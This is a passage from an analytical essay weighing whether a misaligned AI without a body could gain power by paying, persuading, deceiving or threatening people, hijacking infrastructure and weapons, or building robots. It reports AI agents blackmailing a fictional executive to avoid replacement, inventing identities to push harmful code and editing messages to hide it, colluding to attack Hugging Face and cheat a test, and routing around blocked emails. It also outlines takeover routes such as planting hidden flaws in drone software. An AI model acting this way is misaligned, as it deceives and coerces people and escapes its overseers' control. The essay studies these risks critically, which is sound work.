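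An AI could blur the line in the same way. Suppose it had run a country's hospitals well for years, then asked for a favour in return for continuing. The government might see this as an ordinary business proposal. The request would be much more like the island case if the AI had also made sure that nobody else could run the hospitals.

### What makes a threat work

Schelling adds that the victim must know what the coercer wants and believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. Little of this requires a physical presence, as three familiar kinds of coercer show.

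A blackmailer can work entirely by email from another continent. If the victim refuses, the harm comes from a spouse, an employer or the police, who act for their own reasons and may never learn who the blackmailer was.

A ransomware gang locks an organisation's files and demands money for the key. The gang created the need for the key, like the employer who keeps the worker on the island, even though the key may look like an offer once the files are locked. The victim also has to believe that the gang will hand over a working key, so even ransomware gangs benefit from a reputation for keeping their word.

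A state can threaten sanctions, which stop banks and companies from dealing with the target, without ever sending a soldier abroad. The banks and companies comply because they fear fines at home. The state has coerced the target in Nozick's sense if the target changes its policy to avoid the sanctions, but has hurt it without coercing it if the target puts up with them. Schelling remarks that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve.

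Anderson thinks Nozick's analysis misses that such threats are credible because somebody has the power to enforce them. Banks obey a sanctions order because courts and police can enforce it. A robber with a toy gun succeeds only because other robbers have used real ones, so Anderson calls the robber a free rider on their violence. Even cutting people off from food and shelter works only if someone physically prevents them from taking what they need.

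This is a good argument for taking the body objection seriously, but it doesn't show that the coercer must have a body. A blackmailer who threatens to report a crime relies on the force of the law, and an AI could do the same.

An AI would find it harder to make threats openly, in its own name. Anderson points out that people may not believe a threat that relies on unfamiliar powers, even if they ought to be frightened. States and Mafias have a record of punishing those who defy them, and no AI has one. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, adds that the other side must believe that whoever makes a threat intends to carry it out, as well as being able to. An AI could avoid the problem by posing as a human criminal, but it would then be making private threats in other people's names, which is much less than governing. To rule openly, it would probably have to carry out some threats first,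 which would give its opponents the clear warning that helps them unite.

Lacking a body would help the AI in one respect. Schelling observes that a threat of damage does not work against an unmanned vehicle. People could not threaten to hurt an AI or its family, so they would have to threaten its goals, most obviously by threatening to switch it off.

### Dictators and imprisoned gang leaders

*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, a human dictator could not significantly change it either, since a dictator cannot invade another country alone.

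Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller answer in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that can reach its users or the internet could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that it could get control of robots, either by hacking them or because companies would put it in charge of them. They add that it might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants in a laboratory. They think people who believe an AI is confined to a computer haven't imagined it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

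The comparison with dictators shows that rulers don't need physical strength of their own, but it leaves out why people obey them. Soldiers obey a dictator because they hope for pay and promotion, and because they expect other soldiers to punish them if they refuse. When they stop expecting to be punished, the dictator can fall quickly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army changed sides in December 1989, and he fled the capital the same day.

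Gang leaders in prison also rely on other people's bodies. The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, takes a share of street gangs' drug sales in southern California. The dealers pay partly because they expect to go to jail one day, where the gang's members could attack them.

An AI begins without followers of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering model that OpenAI had withdrawn, and note that the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. But those users were asking a company to bring back a product they liked, and they gave up almost nothing by asking. The example would be stronger if they had risked prison to get the model back.

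In place of followers, an AI would need people who did what it wanted for money, by mistake, out of conviction or from fear, or machines that could do the same work. It would have to check that they had done it, and its copies might be good at checking. It would also need a way to punish refusal that did not depend on the people who might refuse. For small jobs, money and secrets could be enough.

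Large jobs would be harder to hide. In the discussion at Understanding AI, Lee asks how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Small secret workshops might escape notice, but Lee doubts they could produce the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

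Another participant replied that an AI would not need loyal conspirators if it could take over systems that people already trust, such as the software that tells warehouse workers what to pack or drivers where to turn. This is a good answer to the problem of finding followers, because the workers and drivers would not know that they were helping. But they would be following the instructions because they trusted the warehouse or the map, and could stop once they learned that the AI was giving them. A dictator can send the police after people who stop obeying, but an AI could do that only if it controlled a government whose police still followed orders, or had machines that could make the arrests.

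## Getting people to act: pay, persuasion, deception and threats

An AI that cannot punish people for refusing has to give them some other reason to help. Wages are the most ordinary one. A hired worker does not have to like the employer, share its aims or even know that it is an AI.

### Pay

An AI would first need money of its own. The best measure of what it could earn is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

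An AI that fell short on nearly three freelance jobs in five could still earn money by sticking to the kinds of work it does well and taking on thousands of jobs at once. Keeping the money would be harder, because an agent's earnings normally go to the person or company that runs it. To keep them, a misaligned AI would need clients, bank accounts and computers that its developers didn't know about. It would also compete with every other AI people can rent, which pushes prices down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that already runs an office shop at a profit, but the people around that agent know it is an AI.

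An AI with money can already hire people for physical work. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the website RentAHuman for this purpose. As Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains, people list their location, skills and hourly rate. An AI agent searches the listings, books someone and pays from its own digital wallet. The jobs include picking up packages, taking photographs and attending meetings.

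It is hard to tell how much work gets done this way. Early on, the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles (Landes, *Rent-a-Human*, 2026). One job, collecting a package for $40, attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. A reporter spent two days on the site and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026). The site has since claimed over 500,000 people in more than a hundred countries, though heise online's *Rent a human* reports that humans write some of the requests and that others are nonsense. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the jobs and found that 99, about a third, came in through channels meant for software. It also found six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud. On a page at the startup investor Y Combinator, the company describes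 more serious uses, such as a laundromat with an AI manager.

People will evidently apply to work for an AI, and the unfinished $40 errand suggests that a shortage of applicants is not holding the service back. The AI still has to choose someone reliable, explain the job and check the result from a distance. These are ordinary management problems, and better models will probably handle them better.

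Pay works less well when the job is dangerous or obviously criminal. Some workers would refuse, some would ask for much more, and some would take the money and call the police. An AI could try to avoid this by splitting a job into errands that look harmless, but then it has more work to check, and someone has to put the pieces together. Hired helpers also have no reason to stay if somebody else pays better, and governments can outbid almost anyone and freeze the accounts that the wages come from.

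### Persuasion

Someone persuaded to help needs no wages and might accept risks that a hired helper would not. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people and found that models are very persuasive under the right conditions.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or the model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 65%. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

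*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that tailoring arguments to each listener hardly made AI more persuasive, although many people had concluded that AI would persuade this way. Its experiments were much larger than earlier ones, with 76,977 British adults talking to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the factual claims that combination made were inaccurate.

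AI also persuades better than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters still lost to the AI after it had coached them for eight hours.

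Human persuaders matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive it was. Whether the claims were true made little difference. An advantage that comes from volume should be greatest with people who are reading alone with time to spare, and might be much smaller with a minister who has ten minutes and a staff to check the facts.

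The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect almost disappeared. Lin and colleagues found a similar decline in real election campaigns. Their chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in the United States, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to notes on the study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

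An AI could repeat the conversation, but the total effect would be limited if each effect fades in the same way. For example, if every monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one, the total levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points.

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes made people more likely to sign by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Using facts and evidence was the best method for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came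 mainly from people who already supported it.

The contest with human persuaders also measured donations. People who had talked to an AI about the charity Save the Children gave it 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by less than 7 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

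AI therefore seems better at getting sympathisers to do something small than at turning opponents into followers. A simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows how an AI might use a sympathiser. Claude Opus 4.5 played an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and concluded that the company had misreported a safety test. After its bosses told it to drop the matter and the system blocked its emails to outsiders, it turned to a nervous junior researcher. It warned her about the risk to her job, but also gave her evidence, told her time was running out, and helped her word a message that she posted where other companies could see it. Another AI played the researcher, so the simulation shows what the model would try, but little about what a real employee with a career to lose would do.

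All these experiments kept people in front of a persuasive AI, usually for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary purposes. With some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely opinions are spread). One openly persuasive conversation moved other users by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, that single conversation would have changed the vote by about 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of stealth by about one.

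The stealthy chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade. It could have raised the subject more often, but users would have noticed. This is the best evidence against the fear that a popular chatbot could secretly persuade a whole population, though the study covered only one topic and eight weeks.

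For an AI looking for helpers, the average effect on people would matter less than the few who respond most strongly. If it talked to a hundred million people and one in a million became devoted to it, it would have a hundred devotees. None of these experiments was designed to find such people. The nearest real example is the users who campaigned for GPT-4o in 2025, whose attachment grew out of long use and flattery, which short experiments do not reproduce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the strength of the reaction surprised several OpenAI researchers. In response, OpenAI restored the model to paying users within days, but removed it from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026, despite new protests.

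Opponents of an AI could use the same methods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small open-weight model was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when it chose the most promising of twelve replies at each turn. If persuasive AI is that easy to obtain, an AI trying to win over the public would have to argue against other AIs that were just as persuasive.

### Deception

A person deceived into helping an AI does not have to agree with its plan or even know that it has one. The clearest real case is in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17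 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several human identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look innocent and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It also left behind notes and accounts that later agents found and used.

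The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it on an isolated system. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic, which led to a shutdown within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that several attempts failed only narrowly, because someone happened to be careful.

It is debatable how much we can infer about a takeover from this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, although agents broke the rules in other runs too. AISI also cannot tell whether the agent always knew the people were real. Still, an AI invented people and used them to pressure a stranger without anyone suggesting it, which had been mostly a theoretical worry until then.

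Deception can also get a crowd to act. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions an AI that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist, even though it wasn't trying to deceive them. They were easy to attract because going to a parade takes little effort, but they had no reason to stay once they saw there was no parade.

An AI can send any number of false messages, but each one gives somebody a chance to notice. Suppose each person it approaches has a 1% chance of being fooled and a 5% chance of reporting the attempt. If it approaches a hundred people, it has a 63% chance of fooling at least one, and a better than 99% chance that at least one reports it. A thief who needs a single password might accept those odds, but they are far worse for an AI that has to keep hundreds of people deceived for years.

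### Threats

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether 16 models from several companies would use blackmail. Each model was put in charge of email at a fictional firm, where it could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added a little to its instructions.

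The researchers deliberately left the models few alternatives to threats. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic says the models preferred ethical means when they had them. The experiment showed that models would make threats, but it could not show whether the threats would work, because Kyle was fictional.

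According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, which means none of them blackmailed Kyle. Training them to explain why one action is better than another helped more than just showing them examples of good behaviour. But in its report on Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic warns that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real emergencies. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this warning. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

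Something like a real threat has also occurred. In early 2026 an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. The maintainer did not give in, and the agent had no further means of pressure because it had already published the attack.

Even a more careful AI would have trouble controlling people through blackmail. Many people have no secret that they would betray their country or employer to protect. Because an AI can make endless copies of a secret, it also can't prove that giving in will end the blackmail. And the first threat gives the victim a strong personal reason to want the AI switched off. Blackmail might get a password or a signature from one person, but to run an organisation with it, the AI would have to keep many frightened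 people from talking to one another.

### From one helper to a ministry

Even willing helpers may lack the necessary skill. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that an AI might need only a couple of assistants in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

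People who had the AI still got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that it made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems solved at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. The gap between these results suggests that much of what the novices in the laboratory lacked was hands-on practice, and both groups there named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

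The laboratory trial is more than a year old, which is a long time in AI, and the novices decided for themselves what to ask. An AI in charge of the work could instead watch through a camera and correct each mistake. It could also hire trained technicians, but they would be more likely than novices to recognise what they were making and ask questions.

Helpers may also reveal the plan. Suppose each one independently has a 1% chance each month of telling someone in authority. With ten helpers, the chance that the secret lasts a year is 0.99^120, or about 30%. With a hundred, it is less than one in 100,000. The AI could improve those odds by keeping helpers ignorant of the plan and of one another, but helpers who don't know the plan can't take much initiative in carrying it out.

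Persuading a ministry is harder than persuading one person, mainly because of how organisations make decisions. Suppose that 10% of officials would do what an AI wanted anyway, and that it persuades another 20%, roughly its effect on signing a petition. If it needs any one of five officials to agree, it succeeds 83% of the time. If it needs all five, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. One official is usually enough to steal a password, but large payments and new laws mostly need several signatures, which governments require so that one corrupt or foolish official cannot act alone. The 20% figure is also generous, since these officials would be risking prison.

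The habit of obedience that helps a coup succeed would help an AI too. An AI that won over a minister would not have to persuade the minister's clerks. This is the best answer from those who think an AI could gain control, and it explains how Qin could weaken whole states by bribing a few of their officials. But the clerks would be obeying the minister, and only while the orders looked lawful and the minister stayed in office. The minister's rivals would also have reason to expose the AI's role.

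To go from getting people to run errands to governing them, the AI would need regular access to the people who matter, and its influence on them would have to last longer than the changes of opinion in these experiments did. It would have to keep its helpers from sharing what they knew with each other, and recruit replacements faster than its opponents could win helpers over. Above all, people would have to keep obeying when doing so required large sacrifices. No experiment has come close to testing that. The largest sacrifices researchers have measured are signing a petition and giving up part of a £1 bonus.

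## Machines as a means of force: infrastructure, weapons and robots

An AI that controlled enough machines could do without most human helpers, who expect wages and might change their minds or call the police. It could also use the machines to punish people who refused its orders, which it cannot do with money and messages alone.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) says an AI could get military power in three ways. It could take over the weapons that armies already have, build its own, or get armies not to fight, for example by threatening or tricking their leaders into ordering them to stand down. Steckler, who once commanded a unit with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, thinks all three are much harder than many people in AI safety assume.

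The essay is a response to people such as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra fears that a rogue group of AI agents could come to run the company that built them, and that governments and armies may by then depend on such systems so heavily that the agents could seize military power. *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises this view.

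### What hackers have managed to break

An AI's most direct access to machinery is through the computers that control it. States have attacked machinery this way since the late 2000s, so there is some evidence of how much damage such attacks do.

The most famous case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until many of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attack.

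In December 2015, Russian hackers switched off about 30 electricity substations in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and switched them back on by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. A year later, a second attack used software that could do the switching by itself and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russia's missiles and drones have since done far more damage to the grid than its hackers did.

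These attacks had small effects partly because the attackers chose few targets. An AI with thousands of copies could attack everywhere at once, and the number of repair crews would then matter. If a country had 200 crews that could each restore five substations a day, repairing 30 substations would take a morning, but repairing 5,000 would take five days, and the AI could attack again as soon as the crews reconnected the computers. Ukraine's operators dealt with that danger by running their substations by hand for months. A country with a more automated grid might not have enough trained staff for that. Replacements for the largest transformers can also take more than a year to arrive.

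*Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which an AI uses Stuxnet's trick on the whole world. People would keep seeing normal readings on their screens while the AI took control of everything behind them, and it would turn weapons on them only once they had already lost. But the trick worked at Natanz because the operators had little except their screens to tell them how fast the centrifuges were spinning. Even there, the operators could see that centrifuges were breaking, and international inspectors watched Iran replace them. An AI trying this on the whole world would have to deceive people about things they can check by looking out of the window or ringing a colleague.

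### What AI hackers can reach in 2026

AI systems now have much of the hacking skill that once only states had. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Anthropic found "nation-state-level hacking ability" in its Mythos model in March 2026.

The Hugging Face incident in July showed such skill in use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which had the answers to a test they were trying to cheat on. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the agents,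 the first in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board.

So hundreds of copies can attack a company together without their developer noticing, which makes it risky to rely on developers to stop them. But the agents were trying to get test answers, which didn't require control of any machinery. They moved from one set of computers to another. The software that runs a power station or a chemical plant is a different kind of target, because much of it is old and specific to one site. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Natanz to do any damage. An AI could probably write such an attack faster than people can, but it would still have to find out how each plant works.

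*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress other people. Steckler answers more specifically, arguing that even with total control of the internet and the power grid, a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of the equipment in one particular unit, including its drones.

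### Why most weapons are hard to hijack

An AI would struggle to seize most military equipment by hacking, because guards protect it, people operate it, and it has no internet connection. The United States has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships, and millions of small arms, such as rifles, that have no software to hack. The drones that armies advertise as "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, such as programs that recognise a target, rather than general-purpose models. People also have to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The country would have to scrap much of this arsenal and buy replacements that do not exist yet before an AI could take it over this way.

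Steckler expects AI to spread slowly through the US military, and cites an August 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of the barriers. The military's history supports this. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted charges hopeless. The Defense Department ran part of its nuclear command system on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack plane in 1986, but was still flying it nearly forty years later.

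Guards are less of an obstacle than they used to be, though. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries at bombers parked on guarded Russian airfields. Drivers who reportedly knew nothing about the hidden cargo had taken the lorries deep into Russia. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. An AI that could arrange a similar attack could destroy bombers without hijacking them, but it would still have no air force of its own. The Ukrainian operation also took a year and a half to prepare, had a pilot for every drone, and left Russia able to continue the war.

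An army with working helicopters also needs fuel, food and spare parts, which come from civilian firms that do use the internet. Steckler's unit could have kept its equipment safe from hackers and still run short of diesel. A shortage like that would weaken an army over weeks but would not put it under the attacker's command.

### How much armies leave to software

Armies replace aeroplanes slowly, but they have adopted AI software much faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military planning platform, and concludes that AI is now central to American warfare. In August NATO announced that its own version of Maven was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Jacobin's *The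 Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that armies already use AI to direct weapons with very little human oversight.

*AI Futures Project's AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, using Grok as an example. In July 2025, Elon Musk's social network X released an untested update of Grok, its AI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. That same month, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the company that makes Grok.

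Competition also pushes armies to give weapons more autonomy. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but that war may force them to as fighting gets too fast for people to follow. In Ukraine, for example, a drone that can steer itself through the last few hundred metres can still hit its target after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. Both sides also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables. The Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts.

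None of this yet gives an AI control of weapons. Claude helped officers plan, and people flew the planes. But an AI's advice can still lead people to deploy weapons. In September 2026 CNN reported, in a passage quoted in *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), that American forces had set out to intercept a Chinese ship because of an AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made up the cargo. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". American planes were apparently already in the air when human intelligence officers found the error.

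Nobody had tried to deceive the military in that case, so an AI that did try might get further. But getting a military to attack the wrong ship is much easier than getting it to obey someone new. The planes still belonged to the United States, and the pilots turned back when their officers told them to.

An AI could take over existing weapons much more easily if drones could charge, arm and launch themselves, and if a few general-purpose models commanded them or wrote their software. Autonomy can also make some hijacking harder, because a drone that steers itself may ignore radio commands, including a hijacker's. The bigger danger is that a misaligned AI helps write the drone's software years before a takeover and hides a flaw in it. Inspectors would then have to find a flaw left by a better programmer than they are. An AI that got into American drones this way would still not automatically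 get into Chinese or Russian ones, which run different software.

Steckler is therefore right about the armies of 2026. How long the claim continues to hold depends on which weapons governments buy over the next ten years, which they have not yet decided.

### The robots that exist

An AI that cannot take over an arsenal might build one, but it would need factories and robots to do so without people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), which would take ten years at one doubling a year or five years at two. The last column applies this calculation to each type of robot.

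| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | about 28 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | about 82 years |

There are many robots, but most do narrow jobs. Most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms are very useful in factories, where the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. But most of these stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement. Four-legged robots mainly patrol and inspect.

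Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings made for people, which is why takeover scenarios rely on them. As of April 2026, however, most could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière write that most buyers want them for research or marketing. The two think the six-month doubling time for production is probably an anomaly, because doubling output is easy when an industry makes only a few thousand machines.

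Drones are already deadly and plentiful. Ukraine's makers of small attack drones started in workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and came to produce more than two million a year. An AI that commanded a few million self-launching drones could kill a great many people. It could also have drones follow particular people home and threaten them into obeying orders, without physically restraining them. But drones can't mend a power line or load a lorry, so the AI would still need workers.

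### How fast the numbers could grow

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime surges in demand to estimate how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if they suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and money were no obstacle. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and grew 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to a large industry, but this took four years even with government funding. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its previous level.

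Building factories would cause the first delay. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

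The other limit is the supply of parts. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, precise gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year if all of them went into humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips.

Combining the two, they think if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Even 10 million a year would be only about one new humanoid for every 350 workers worldwide.

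These figures are for a world where ordinary managers are in charge and robots do not help to build other robots, so they do not apply to an unconstrained superintelligence. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes what might happen in that case. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, tiny machines assemble almost anything. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

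Kokotajlo described the first stage to Rodriguez. A rich AI company would buy and convert car factories, and would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. An unskilled worker would hold up a phone, and the AI would watch through the camera and explain where each part goes. Kokotajlo also argues that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks because grass does, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse argued from fruit flies.

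Such comparisons don't show that anyone, or any AI, can build machines that grow so fast. A blade of grass grows all its own parts from air, water and soil, while a robot needs chips made in some of the most complicated factories in the world. geohot (2026), drawing on experience of making electronic devices, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that delays come from things like suppliers shipping the wrong part and parts failing after twenty minutes. Making a chip takes three months, and shipping goods from China by sea takes three weeks. An AI could avoid some mistakes and order parts earlier, but it would still have to wait for them to arrive.

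How soon robots could outnumber people depends heavily on their doubling time. Starting from 10 million robots, ten doublings give about 10 billion, more than the number of people. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, and about nine months if it doubled every four weeks. Believers and sceptics could agree about almost everything else and still reach opposite conclusions because they assume different doubling times. The only evidence on this is past industry on one side and biology on the other.

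### The build-up in *AI 2027* and its critics

The most widely read account of a robot build-up is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the darker of its two endings, the United States lets a misaligned superintelligence direct a huge industrial programme to stay ahead of China, and China does much the same. The two countries' AIs secretly reach an agreement, and a single system, Consensus-1, replaces them. By 2030 it has enough robots to do without people, and it kills them with a biological weapon.

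*Astral Codex Ten's My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that this happens so quickly in the story because AI researchers use the existing chips more efficiently. Superintelligence therefore arrives first and builds the factories afterwards. Sceptics usually expect intelligence and industry to grow together over decades, because they think AI research must wait for more computing power, and computing power for factories and permits.

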